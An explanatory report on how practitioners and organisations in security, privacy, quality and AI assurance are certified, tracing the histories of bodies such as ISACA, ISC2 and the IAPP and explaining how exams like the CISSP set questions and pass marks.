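# How Security, Privacy, Quality and AI Practitioners Are Certified, and What Certification Has Failed to Guarantee

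## What a certificate can and cannot say

In certification, an independent body checks whether a person, organisation or product meets published requirements and, if so, issues a written statement confirming it. Employers look for certificates when they hire, companies ask their suppliers for them, and laws or contracts require them in some industries.

Information security, privacy and quality management had large certification systems before AI did. Information security protects data and computer systems from theft, damage and misuse. Privacy work concerns how an organisation collects, uses and shares personal information. Quality management concerns the procedures an organisation follows to keep its products and services consistent. Credentials are now emerging in AI assurance (measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy) and AI governance (the policies,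 roles and controls for managing how an organisation develops and uses AI).

### People, organisations and products

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a common vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines certification as "third-party attestation". Attestation means issuing a statement, after a review of the evidence, that someone or something has fulfilled specified requirements. "Third-party" means that the issuer is independent of the provider and has no stake as a user of what is being assessed. Certification therefore excludes a manufacturer's declaration about its own product and a customer's inspection of a supplier's factory, which is a second-party check.

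Most certificates in these fields concern a person, an organisation or a product. The Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), for example, is a general credential for individual security staff. Auditors certify organisations against ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, by comparing their procedures with the standard. IT products can be certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating their security. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a survey in which Common Criteria certification took six months to a year on average.

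Customers easily mistake certification of an organisation's procedures for certification of its products. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), a global accreditation association until 2026, and ISO tried to prevent this confusion. Their *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000* states that certification to this food safety management standard does not mean that a company will never have to recall a product, that its products are certified, or that a certification body has verified its full compliance with the law.

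The same two bodies had also given customers reason to expect more. According to IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a certified organisation "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". But the auditors examined the organisation's management system rather than the products its customers care about. A general document replaced this text in 2019, but the mismatch remains.

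Certificates are also limited in scope and time. A firm's certificate may cover only one office or service, and customers of the firm's other services learn nothing from it. The issuing body is supposed to repeat its checks at intervals, a process ISO/IEC calls surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder no longer meets the requirements.

### Certification, licence, registration and accreditation

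The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses*, distinguishes certifications from licences by who issues them. A non-governmental body awards a certification after an exam, but the certification does not give its holder legal authority to work. That authority comes from a licence, which a government agency awards. In the United States, a cosmetologist typically needs a licence, while a security analyst with a CISSP does not, and could usually do the same job without the certification.

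Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, call the distinction between mandatory licences and voluntary certifications "somewhat tenuous". In some places, schoolteachers must hold a "certification" that is in effect a licence. Employers can also turn a voluntary certification into a requirement for particular jobs. The US National Academies' *Approaches to Professionalization*, a study of the cybersecurity workforce from the early 2010s, describes a Department of Defense directive that made certification a condition of certain security jobs in the department.

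Computer and mathematical occupations were the only group in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* in which more workers held a certification but no licence (6.9%) than held a licence (6.4%). Among all US workers, 2.5% held only a certification and 21.6% held a licence. Among healthcare practitioners and technicians, the figures were 3.8% and 71.3%. Some of the licences held by computing workers may be unrelated to computing, since the survey would also count a technician's real estate licence. Almost 87% of computer and mathematical workers held neither credential, so employers in this field mostly hire people without one. When employers do rely on a credential, it often comes from a private body rather than a government.

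Registration has two meanings. In the UK government's usage, a professional registration body assesses a person's existing skills, knowledge and experience against the profession's standards. Dentists are an example, and because dentistry is a regulated profession, their registration works much like a licence. In North America, "registration" is also a common word for what the rest of the world calls management-system certification, according to Advisera, a company that sells help with ISO standards.

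An accreditation body examines a certification body and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. In September 2025, for example, the UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems.

The word "certificate" also causes confusion, because a certificate and a certification may look the same on a CV. Training providers give certificates to people who finish a course. The National Academies note that these are generally good for life and that nobody can revoke them, whereas a certification expires unless the holder renews it, and the issuing body can revoke it.

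### The chain of reliance

A customer who trusts a certificate is usually trusting several organisations at once:

Accreditation body → certification body → certificate holder → customer

Suppose a hospital wants to buy payroll software from a company certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. The hospital cannot inspect the company's security, so it relies on the certification body that did. It probably cannot judge that body's auditors either, so it relies on the accreditation body that examined them. Employers rely on the same kind of chain for personnel credentials, with an exam in place of the audit.

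A single international organisation sits above the national accreditation bodies. It replaced the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories on 1 January 2026, as the IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) announced. It runs an arrangement under which accreditation bodies recognise each other's work on the basis of peer evaluation, so at the top of the chain accreditation bodies examine each other.

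ISO writes standards but certifies nobody, and it is not part of the chain even though its name appears on many certificates. Certification bodies can operate without accreditation, and ISO advises customers that an unaccredited body is not necessarily disreputable. So before our hospital relies on a certificate, it has to check whether the body that issued it is accredited.

The assurance passed down the chain also covers less than the customer may hope. The accreditation body vouches for how the certification body works, but does not itself certify the software company. The certification body vouches that the company met the requirements of a standard within a given scope. According to ISO/IEC, such an assurance is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. If the payroll data leaks, whether the hospital can recover any losses will depend on its contract and the law.

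### Why buyers want certificates

The economic case for certificates starts with the fact that sellers often know more about quality than buyers do. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how this can stop trade. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. Every sale could then benefit both sides. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price, p. Only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. That average car is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. Lowering the price only drives out the best of the remaining cars, so in this example no car sells at any price.

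Real markets seldom collapse so completely, but the same problem arises in hiring a security consultant. A company with no security staff cannot tell a careful consultant from a careless one, and if it offers an average fee, the best consultants may look elsewhere. The National Academies found that credentials most help employers of this kind, small organisations without a hiring manager who knows the field well.

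Akerlof listed licences and certification, along with guarantees and brand names, among the institutions that reduce uncertainty about quality. He also warned that such institutions can concentrate power, with harmful effects. His argument leaves open whether the state should require a credential. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled markets where buyers are uncertain about quality and found that a minimum quality standard may or may not leave society better off. A voluntary certificate needs less justification than a licence, because a buyer who thinks it worthless can still hire someone without it.

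Akerlof's account does not explain how a certificate comes to carry information. The training might make people better at their jobs, but *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that a credential can be informative even if earning it teaches nothing. Spence's example was education, but the argument also applies to exams. Suppose half the applicants for a job produce 1 unit of value and the other half produce 2, and employers cannot tell which are which. A credential costs the less able applicants 1.5 units in money, time and effort, and the more able ones 0.75. If employers pay 2 to people with the credential and 1 to people without it, the more able will get it, since they spend 0.75 to gain 1, and the less able will not, since they would spend 1.5 for the same gain. Employers then find that credential holders are more productive and keep paying them more.

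A security exam can sort people because studying for it is presumably easier for someone who already understands security. If a cram course makes passing about equally easy for everyone, the exam sorts them much less well.

Spence also found that every applicant may get a credential even when it tells employers nothing about ability. Suppose the credential costs less able applicants 0.4 units and more able ones 0.2, and employers assume that anyone without it belongs to the less able half. Everyone then gets it, because holders are paid the average wage of 1.5 and anyone without it would be paid 1. Employers see no evidence against the requirement, since they have no applicants without the credential to compare. A certificate's popularity in job advertisements is therefore weak evidence of its worth.

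### Four claims a reader may take from a certificate

Different people may conclude from the same certificate that the holder knows the subject, can do the work or will act honestly, or that hiring the holder will lead to better outcomes. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before, and the following sections test each one. Margolis and colleagues give the general rule for exams that a more ambitious claim needs more evidence, because every step of reasoning between the score and the conclusion has to hold.

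A claim about knowledge is the easiest to support. Examiners have to show that they scored the answers accurately and that a candidate would do about as well on other questions from the same field, and testing organisations have well-developed methods for both. The claim is still modest. Some participants in the National Academies' workshops valued the CISSP as a sign that an applicant had met a minimum level of knowledge, while others pointed out that many very highly qualified applicants had no certification. The Academies' report warned employers against "false certainty", because a firm that insists on certificates may screen out some of the best people, particularly in a field where many experts taught themselves.

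Inferring ability from knowledge assumes that people do at work what they know to be right in an exam room. Margolis and colleagues are cautious about this assumption, because a multiple-choice exam leaves out most of what goes into communication and teamwork, and someone who picks the right answer may not act on it under pressure. They also point out that licensing and certification exams are designed to separate candidates who reach a minimum standard from those who do not, rather than to predict success in a job or rank the people who pass. An employer who prefers the applicant with the higher score is using the exam for something its designers did not intend. For organisations, the corresponding assumption is that those with good procedures follow them on ordinary days, when no auditor is present.

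Knowing more does not make a candidate more honest, and someone who intends to ignore an ethics code can still answer exam questions about it correctly. A certifying body can only punish misconduct afterwards. The National Academies distinguish codes whose breach can lead to loss of the credential from codes that nobody can enforce, and only the first kind gives a dishonest holder something to lose. Even then, someone has to discover the breach and report it.

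Most buyers ultimately want better outcomes, such as fewer data breaches, fewer defective products and fewer people harmed by AI systems. These outcomes are also the hardest to trace to a certificate, because they depend on budgets, colleagues, managers and luck as well as on the holder. Where a licence is required, researchers cannot compare the work of people who passed with that of people who failed, because those who fail never get to practise. Voluntary certification allows a comparison with uncertified people in the same jobs, but people and companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and those who do may have been better or worse before they applied.

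## How security, privacy and quality work acquired certifying bodies

Most of the bodies that certify quality, security and privacy staff began as associations of people already doing the work. The founders wanted to exchange advice and persuade employers that theirs was a serious occupation. The associations added credentials later, and demand for them grew once governments and large customers began to require either the certificate or the kind of work it covered.

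### Quality: from engineers' exams to ISO 9000

In quality work, individuals could earn a credential before firms could. Seventeen local quality societies in the United States merged in 1946 to form the American Society for Quality Control, now the American Society for Quality (ASQ). Many of their members had learned statistical methods of inspection during the war, when the government needed factories to make reliable munitions quickly. The society held its first Certified Quality Engineer exam in 1968. Its income comes from membership dues and sales of exams, courses, books and conference places.

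Certification of firms grew out of military purchasing. In the 1970s Britain's Ministry of Defence required its suppliers to run documented quality systems and sent its own staff to assess them. Other large buyers did the same, so several teams of assessors might visit the same factory, each with its own requirements. In 1979 the British Standards Institution published BS 5750, a common standard for quality systems. A supplier could now pay one independent body to assess it and show the same certificate to all its customers.

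The British government promoted certification heavily in the 1980s. Its 1982 white paper, *Standards, Quality and International Competitiveness*, presented certification as a way to help British firms compete, and a national quality campaign followed in 1983. Later in the decade the government paid part of the cost of consultants who helped smaller firms set up quality systems.

As certification spread, the number of assessors grew, and buyers had no easy way to tell which ones were competent. In 1984 the Institute of Quality Assurance, a British professional body, set up a national register of people qualified to assess quality systems. It became the International Register of Certificated Auditors (IRCA), which the same institute, now the Chartered Quality Institute, still runs. Assessors joined by completing an approved course and showing a record of audits. IRCA certifies individual auditors,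 not the firms they audit. It charges auditors fees to stay on the register and charges training companies to approve their courses.

ISO published the first ISO 9000 standards in 1987, drawing heavily on BS 5750. Certification then spread around the world through supply contracts. In the mid-1990s, for example, Chrysler and General Motors set deadlines for their direct suppliers to be certified to QS-9000, which added the car industry's requirements to those of ISO 9001. These suppliers needed the certificate whether or not they thought the standard improved their products.

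### Security: from computer auditors to the CISSP

The first lasting credential in information security came from auditing. In the late 1960s large companies were moving their records onto mainframe computers, and few auditors knew how to check them. Eugene Frank, one of a group in Los Angeles who began meeting over dinner to compare methods, recalled that "everyone was flying by the seat of their pants". According to ISACA, seven of the group incorporated the Electronic Data Processing Auditors Association, as ISACA was then called, in October 1969. Its early presidents worked for aerospace companies, an accounting firm and a life insurer.

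The association almost failed when most of its board resigned in 1971. In 1973 the Equity Funding scandal, in which an American insurer had used computers to help invent policies, gave companies a reason to take computer auditing seriously. The association published *Control Objectives*, a guide to good practice in auditing computer systems, in 1975. By 1976 it had 1,500 members and one full-time employee. It introduced its Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) credential in 1978. ISACA explains that the new occupation needed credibility as well as the knowledge that publications and conferences could supply.

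Security specialists organised later. Idaho State University (2009) traces their effort to a workshop it hosted in 1986 for six other organisations interested in making computer security a profession. In 1988 the US government's standards institute, NIST, and an association of federal security educators ran a conference at the university on a standard curriculum. Several groups that were planning their own credentials agreed to form a consortium instead. In 1989 it became a non-profit corporation called the International Information System Security Certification Consortium, now ISC2.

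ISC2's recognised founders include professional societies for security specialists, data processing managers and Canadian computing staff. Two US government agencies, NIST and the National Security Agency, also helped to create ISC2, which became the leading private certifier in security. Eight computing societies had already joined together in 1973 to set up the Institute for Certification of Computing Professionals, partly to share the cost of running exams.

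The consortium then had to decide what a security professional should know. According to ISC2 (2024), it completed its first Common Body of Knowledge, the list of topics behind the exam, in 1992 and introduced the CISSP in 1994. The first candidates were information security managers at the US Postal Service, who sat the exam in spring 1994, according to a biography of the co-founder *Harold F. Tipton*. Most of the founders expected the number of certified people to peak at a few thousand. It had passed 165,000 by March 2024 (ISC2, 2024) and was about 191,000 at the end of 2025.

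### Privacy: from a club of privacy officers to the CIPP

In 2000 most large companies had no privacy officer. Agnes Bundy Scanlan, a bank executive, recalled asking "What's that?" when her human resources director suggested the job. She took it and became the first chair of a new association of about 100 members, as McGrail recounts in *17 years, 30,000 members, and no end in sight*. Laws were starting to create such jobs. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, for example, required American financial firms to tell customers how they shared personal information.

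The Privacy Officers Association merged with a rival in 2002 and became the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) in 2003. According to Bryant, in *Celebrating 20 years*, it had 300 members in December 2002, when it announced that J. Trevor Hughes would be its executive director. Hughes came from the Network Advertising Initiative, an association of online advertising companies, and was still running the IAPP twenty years later, when it had more than 75,000 members.

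Technology companies helped pay for the first privacy credential. The IAPP began work on its Certified Information Privacy Professional (CIPP) in early 2004 with grants from Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft, as Route Fifty reported in *Privacy credential established for government professionals* (2005). IBM then gave a grant for a version for government staff, and its chief privacy officer praised the result in a news release. Companies with a large stake in privacy rules therefore helped fund the work of deciding what a privacy expert should know. This does not show that they bent the exam in their favour, since they were also among the relatively few employers with privacy officers and so were an obvious place to look for help.

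The CIPP grew out of the need to understand a complicated set of new privacy laws. Hughes told members in 2013 that most of the IAPP's early programming had addressed the question "What do these things say?" By then just under 6,000 people had earned the CIPP, according to *IAPP launches new certification* (Pfeifle, 2013). The new certification was the Certified Information Privacy Manager, which covers how to run a privacy programme.

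### Members admitted without an exam

A new credential is hard to launch because employers have no reason to ask for one that nobody holds, and until they do, experienced practitioners have little reason to sit the exam. Certifying bodies often get around this with a limited period of "grandfathering", during which they admit experienced people without an exam.

ISACA let practitioners apply for the CISA on the strength of their experience until June 1979. ISACA's *Making the Mark* reports that two-thirds of the applications arrived in the last two days. A postman had to drag them in bags to the house of the association's only office employee. The first exam took place in 1981, and a little over 200 people earned the credential after it.

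ISC2 also waived the exam for people with enough years of specific experience. About 500 applied and 300 qualified, and Idaho State University describes those 300 as the first CISSPs. ISC2 says there were 46 holders in the first year. The two figures conflict unless ISC2 is counting only those who passed the exam.

ISC2 and ISACA have used the same method for later credentials. In 2004 ISC2 opened a grandfathering route for CISSPs who wanted its advanced credentials in security architecture and management, as Help Net Security reported in *(ISC)2 Offers Grandfathering Process For Advanced Architecture And Management Certifications*. ISACA had certified 1,000 people in its new risk credential, the CRISC, months before the first exam in June 2011, according to Global Security Mag's *ISACA Certifies 1,000th CRISC*. The IAPP launched its government credential in July 2005 and scheduled an exam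 in Washington for 9 September that year, two days after an all-day training session.

Grandfathering makes a certificate less informative, though there is a reasonable case for it, since somebody has to write the first exam and experienced practitioners are the obvious people to do it. In Spence's account, a credential sorts people because it is harder for the less able to obtain. A poor auditor can fill in a form about ten years of work about as easily as a good one, and an employer who sees "CISA" on a CV cannot tell which route the holder took. The rush before the 1979 deadline suggests that many auditors wanted to avoid the exam.

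### What the bodies sell and who makes people buy it

ISACA, ISC2 and the IAPP are non-profits, but they depend on sales. An undated guide, ANSI's *Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) Certification*, lists the CISSP exam at $749. ISC2 also sells educational products built on its body of knowledge. IAPP membership cost $250 a year in about 2018 and brought discounts on training and conferences, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The IAPP took in $42.5 million that year and spent $30 million.

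Publications and events were important sources of income from the start. ISACA's charitable foundation was close to bankruptcy in 1979 and survived on a $10,000 grant from the association. A year later it had raised $1.2 million through fundraisers and publication sales, according to ISACA.

This business model gives a certifying body two conflicting incentives. It earns more when more people sit its exams, so it has a reason to make its credential attractive and to launch new ones. But people will stop paying if employers decide the credential is worthless, so it also has a reason to keep standards up. The second incentive is weaker when a rule requires the credential, because people then have to buy it whatever they or their employers think of it.

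In 2004, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 8570, which required security staff to be certified. The directive and the manual that followed sorted security jobs into categories and levels and listed the commercial certifications that would satisfy each. The CISSP appeared in the technical, managerial and system architecture categories. Listed certifications needed accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. According to ISC2, the CISSP became the first security credential with this accreditation in 2004.

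Directive 8140 replaced 8570 in 2015, but the detailed manual on qualifications did not appear until 2023. The newer rules sort people by the work they do and let them meet the basic requirement through approved education, training or certification, so the department now depends less on private exams.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased demand for auditors indirectly. It made executives of listed American companies answerable for their companies' financial controls, and the companies increasingly turned to ISACA for guidance on complying. The law did not require anyone to hold a CISA, but the controls it covered ran on computers, so companies needed people who could audit those systems.

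The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, had a similar influence on privacy. Public authorities must appoint a data protection officer, as must organisations whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale processing of sensitive data about them. The officer needs expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, but not a certificate. Many people came to the role from other jobs. The IAPP's 30,000th member managed data protection for a European telecoms association without formal training in the field. McGrail reports that the member had signed up for GDPR training to help her as a data protection officer.

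In privacy, as in security, the number of certificate holders depends partly on what the rules require. *IAPP hits 25k certifications globally* (Duball) reports that the IAPP's total had doubled since 2016 and that the number of European CIPPs had tripled in two years. The European version made up half of that year's certifications, which is hard to explain without the GDPR. The IAPP's certification director argued that numbers, which were already growing before the regulation, would have grown anyway because of the programme's quality.

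### The dispute over whether security was ready

By 2010 the Defense Department's certification rule was several years old, and some prominent experts thought the exams it relied on tested the wrong things. The Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency, convened by the Washington think tank CSIS, made their case that year in *A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity*. The report included an estimate that the United States had about 1,000 people with the specialised skills to operate effectively in cyberspace and needed 10,000 to 30,000.

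The commission said existing certification was worse than inadequate because it created "a dangerously false sense of security". It argued that people and employers were spending scarce resources on credentials that did not demonstrably improve their ability to deal with security risks, and that the credentials tested expertise in documenting compliance with policies and laws rather than the skills that mattered, which were preventing, finding and stopping attacks.

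The commission compared cybersecurity with nineteenth-century medicine, a growing field full of self-taught practitioners, only some of them competent. Medicine had introduced accreditation and specialist qualifications, and the commission wanted similar measures for cybersecurity, including technically rigorous certifications with a monitored practical component. Its draft went further and proposed a licensing system like those for doctors and accountants. After the security industry objected, the commission softened some of its recommendations but kept a Board of Information Security Examiners as a long-term goal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity professionals see skills gap in federal government*.

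Alan Paller, research director of the training company SANS, agreed with the diagnosis. He told Dark Reading that certifications mostly measured soft skills, which had been enough 25 years earlier, before states and organised criminals began serious attacks. He argued that someone could comfortably pass the common exams with no idea how to take apart the malware in a recent attack on Siemens equipment. Paller had a commercial interest, since SANS sold technical training and its affiliate sold technical certifications. But a multiple-choice exam on security management would not test the skill he described.

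The security researcher Michal Zalewski (2010), in *Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency and your right to cyber*, thought the commission was probably right to criticise existing certifications, but found it bizarre to use their failings as an argument for a federal certification programme. The criticism and the proposal are compatible if existing exams test the wrong things, since a new exam could test something else, but the commission gave no evidence that a federal board would write a better one.

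ISC2 responded with a survey of about 700 security professionals in government and industry. According to Nextgov's *Solving the Shortage of Cyber Pros* (2010), 48% agreed that there was a gap between existing certification programmes and the skills needed at work, which was a large part of the commission's complaint. Respondents were less favourable to the commission's remedies. Nearly 54% thought that spending money on exclusively technical training and certification would not solve the problem. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 48.7% opposed licensing, more than double the share who supported it.

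The most widely quoted result was that 69% opposed a government-run board of examiners. But the question, as Kubota of Federal News Radio quoted it, was whether such a board "would close this gap" between certifications and skills. A respondent could answer no and still think a board would help. Respondents also had a personal stake, since many might have had to pass a new exam to keep working.

ISC2's executive director, W. Hord Tipton, complained that the critics had given no data showing fatal flaws in existing certification. He was right that the commission's report rested on its members' consensus. But a survey of opinions could not show that the existing credentials worked, either. Both sides needed evidence comparing the performance of certified and uncertified staff, and neither provided it.

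In Route Fifty's *Cyber educators to Congress* (2010), Tipton conceded of the CISSP, "We probably built the wrong credential first in terms of a career path". The CISSP required five years of experience, so newcomers had to wait years for a professional certification. ISC2 was developing entry-level credentials to fill the gap.

That summer ISC2, ISACA and two other industry bodies had written to members of Congress to argue against federal licensing or oversight of certification. They warned that another credential could "splinter and confuse a market which is consolidating and cooperating effectively". ISC2's founders had come together in 1988 because of the same worry about competing credentials, but by 2010 the argument also protected organisations that were already selling them. Spidalieri, in *Professionalizing Cybersecurity*, later found that certifications were instead "highly fragmented,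 competing, and often confusing".

ISC2 opposed a government exam that would compete with its own, but it supported government mandates for exams that private bodies already offered. In a press release, *(ISC)²® Delivers Recommendations for Solving the U.S. Government Cyber Security Skills Gap*, it recommended that all US government agencies adopt the Defense Department's 8570 model.

### The National Research Council's tests

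The Department of Homeland Security asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, whether making cybersecurity more of a profession would help. The Council's report, *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013), is the source of the National Academies' warnings in the previous section about relying too much on certificates. Its committee concluded that cybersecurity was a broad field of many occupations that had "not yet sufficiently crystallized into specific professions", and that threats and technologies were changing too quickly to risk the rigidity that professional status often brings.

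The committee set two preconditions for professionalising any occupation through certification, licensing or another mechanism. The chapter *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity* gives the full list.

1. The occupation has well-defined characteristics. These are stable knowledge and skill requirements, stable roles and boundaries with other occupations, clear career ladders, and agreed ethical standards. An occupation need not have all of them, but it is readier if it has more.
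2. There is credible evidence of deficiencies in the workforce, such as poor skills, doubts about practitioners' legitimacy or a lack of accountability. Advocates should identify each deficiency separately and make a compelling argument that the proposed mechanism would remedy it.

Saying only that security needs better people does not meet the second condition, because different problems need different remedies. The committee's leaders gave examples in a later article, *Would Cybersecurity Professionalization Help Address the Cybersecurity Crisis?*. If practitioners let their hands-on skills lapse, the answer might be continuing education and practical tests. If they behave unethically, a harder knowledge exam would do little, and a formal authority has to be able to enforce rules.

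Even an occupation that meets both conditions faces three trade-offs, the first of which concerns the supply of workers. A recognised profession can attract people by making the career visible and showing them how to enter it. But requirements also keep people out, as when an employer insists on a bachelor's degree for a technical job that someone with a two-year degree and a practical exam could do. Requirements can also drive out existing workers. The article's example is a healthcare professional who has taken on some security duties and must now satisfy the requirements of two occupations.

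The second trade-off is that a credential gives employers information about candidates but can also give them false certainty, leading them to turn away talented self-taught people. Security work also changes quickly, so a certificate may describe the job as it was when the holder applied for it.

The third sets the benefits of agreed standards against the risks of obsolescence and ossification. Standards take time to agree on, so the required knowledge may be out of date by the time it is written down. Ossification occurs when a standard discourages people from developing further, for instance when they stop learning once they have passed. The committee suggested testing fundamental concepts where possible, dividing the field into narrower specialties, updating content faster and requiring people to recertify.

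The committee found that digital forensics for use in court was the only widely accepted case for professionalisation at the time. Procedures and the law define that work fairly narrowly, and periodic recertification can keep up with accepted techniques. But some agencies that employed forensic examiners did not want external certification. The committee thought it too early to license security staff in general, because security engineering was not yet as reliable as the branches of engineering that governments license.

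Both sides of the 2010 dispute had a weakness under these criteria. The CSIS commission had identified a shortage of technical skill but had not shown that a board of examiners would fix it. ISC2's credential covered many different jobs, and the committee warned against setting a single list of professional requirements for distinct occupations. It did not ask ISC2 to withdraw the CISSP, and employers who found certification useful could still ask for it. The committee suggested that encouraging credentials might often be wiser than requiring them.

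### What has happened since

The United States has not introduced a general licence for security staff, and private certification has kept growing. ISC2 now offers an entry-level credential, Certified in Cybersecurity, which requires no work experience. In 2022 it promised free training and exams for a million people, which partly addresses the career gap Tipton described.

Practical testing has been less successful. In 2015 ISACA launched the CSX Practitioner, an exam in which candidates worked through realistic security problems in a virtual laboratory. This was close to what the commission had asked for, and ISACA promoted it as the first credential of its kind not tied to a particular vendor's products. ISACA now lists it among its retired credentials, while the older CISA continues. The exam's closeness to the work was evidently not enough to keep it on sale, though one withdrawal does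 not prove that practical exams cannot succeed.

CSIS returned to the subject in 2019 with *The Cybersecurity Workforce Gap* and found that the problems had persisted. The report cited a survey of IT decision-makers in eight countries in which 82% of employers reported a shortage of cybersecurity skills. Employers wanted people who could design secure systems and hunt for hidden weaknesses more than they wanted additional compliance officers. They also lacked common measures of which programmes, certifications and degrees worked best. Most of the criticism concerned university courses, so the report offers little evidence about whether certification had improved.

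The US defence department has extended certification from its own staff to its suppliers. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, many contractors must show that they protect sensitive government information, in some cases by passing an outside assessment. ISACA, a private body, is now the official certifier of the programme's assessors and instructors, which gives it another source of demand backed by government.

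Britain has moved closer to making cybersecurity a conventional profession. The UK Cyber Security Council launched in 2021 with government support and later received a royal charter. It sets standards for the professional titles of Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. Candidates apply in a specialism, such as security governance and risk management or secure system design, and professional bodies licensed by the Council assess their knowledge and experience. These specialisms follow the same logic as the National Research Council's advice to treat cybersecurity as many occupations. Security specialists in Britain can still work without a title.

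## How a job becomes an exam, and how a credential is renewed or withdrawn

Before a certifying body can test security staff, it has to decide what their job consists of. It then writes questions about that job, chooses a pass mark and checks candidates' experience. Later it decides whether each holder should keep the credential. ISC2 has published enough about the CISSP for a reader to follow the whole process.

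### From a list of tasks to a bank of questions

The exam begins with a job task analysis, a study of what people in the occupation do. ISC2 (2024) describes three steps. First, volunteers who hold the credential remove outdated tasks from the current exam outline and add new ones. ISC2 then surveys certificate holders by email about how important and how frequent each task is. Finally, a second group of volunteers reviews the answers and recommends a new outline, including the number of questions for each subject area, or domain.

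ISC2's *CISSP Certification Exam Outline* divides the exam into eight domains. It gives the largest weight, 16%, to security and risk management, and the smallest, 10% each, to asset security and software development security. Candidates answer 75 to 125 scored questions, so about 12 to 20 cover security and risk management and only 8 to 12 cover software development security. An employer who needs someone to review code learns little from so few answers.

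The people who describe the job in this process already hold the credential. They are easy to reach and know the work, but security staff without a CISSP and the employers who hire them have no say. If most holders write policies, the survey will show that writing policies is frequent and important, and the next exam will test it again. Critics who complained in 2010 that exams tested compliance more than technical defence could not expect such a survey to correct the problem quickly.

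Volunteers also write the questions. ISC2's *2025 Annual Report* counts more than 1,800 exam development volunteers that year and over 10,000 questions created or improved across all ISC2 exams. Good multiple-choice questions are hard to write because the wrong answers have to seem plausible to someone who does not know the subject but indefensible to someone who does. ISACA's *CISM Item Development Guide* (2017) gives question writers for its security management credential worked examples, a list of things to avoid and a checklist.

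New questions then go through a trial. Every CISSP exam contains 25 unscored questions, which candidates cannot tell apart from the others. The results show how difficult each question is and whether stronger candidates do better on it. If they do not, the question is probably ambiguous or has the wrong answer marked as correct. In June 2022, ISC2 doubled the number of trial questions to 50 to build up its question bank faster, according to its *Changes to the CISSP Exam Length Coming Soon* (2022). It has since gone back to 25.

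### Setting the pass mark

ISC2 sets the pass mark, or cut score, with a version of the Angoff method. According to ISC2's *Candidate Information Bulletin* (2024), a panel of CISSP holders, guided by a psychometrician (a specialist in designing tests), first agrees on what a "minimally competent candidate" is like. Each panel member then estimates what proportion of such candidates would answer each question correctly. The sum of a member's estimates is that member's cut score, and the average of these scores is the cut score for the exam.

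Here is an invented example with three judges and four questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.60 |
| Judge B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.40 |
| Judge C | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 2.80 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 2.60 |

The judges expect a barely competent candidate to get 2.6 of the four questions right, or 65%. On a 100-question exam of the same difficulty, the cut score would be 65.

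An advantage of this method is that a candidate's result does not depend on who else takes the exam. ISC2 says it does not pass a fixed percentage of candidates. Harder questions also lead to a lower cut score, because judges expect candidates to answer fewer correctly.

But the result depends on who the judges are. Judge B alone would have set the cut score at 60 and Judge C at 70. Replacing Judge B with a second judge who shared Judge C's views would raise the cut score to about 68. Panels are usually larger than three, and in modified versions of the method the judges often discuss and revise their estimates, which reduces the influence of any one person, but the panel still has to judge how much knowledge is enough.

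The CISSP's published pass mark of 700 out of 1,000 is a scaled score, so it does not mean that a candidate must answer 70% of the questions correctly. Scaling lets a testing body report the same pass mark for versions of an exam that differ in difficulty.

### Candidates near the line

Even a well-chosen cut score will put some people on the wrong side. A candidate may happen to get questions on familiar topics, or misread two of them, or sleep badly. Testers estimate the size of such chance effects with the standard error of measurement:

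standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely candidates' scores are spread. Reliability is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates. With an SD of 10 marks and a reliability of 0.9, the standard error is 10 × √0.1, or about 3.2 marks. If a candidate could take many equivalent exams without learning anything or getting tired, about two-thirds of the scores would fall within 3.2 marks of the candidate's average, or "true", score.

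Suppose the cut score is 65 and errors follow the usual bell curve. Someone with a true score of 68 will fail about one time in six, and someone with a true score of 62 will pass about one time in six. Someone whose true score is exactly 65 has an even chance of passing.

Retakes raise a candidate's chance of passing. ISC2 allows up to four attempts in twelve months, with waits of 30, 60 and 90 days between them. A candidate with a true score of 62 who learned nothing between attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in four tries. Many people do study after failing, and some of those who pass later have become competent in the meantime, but the certificate does not distinguish them from people who passed by luck.

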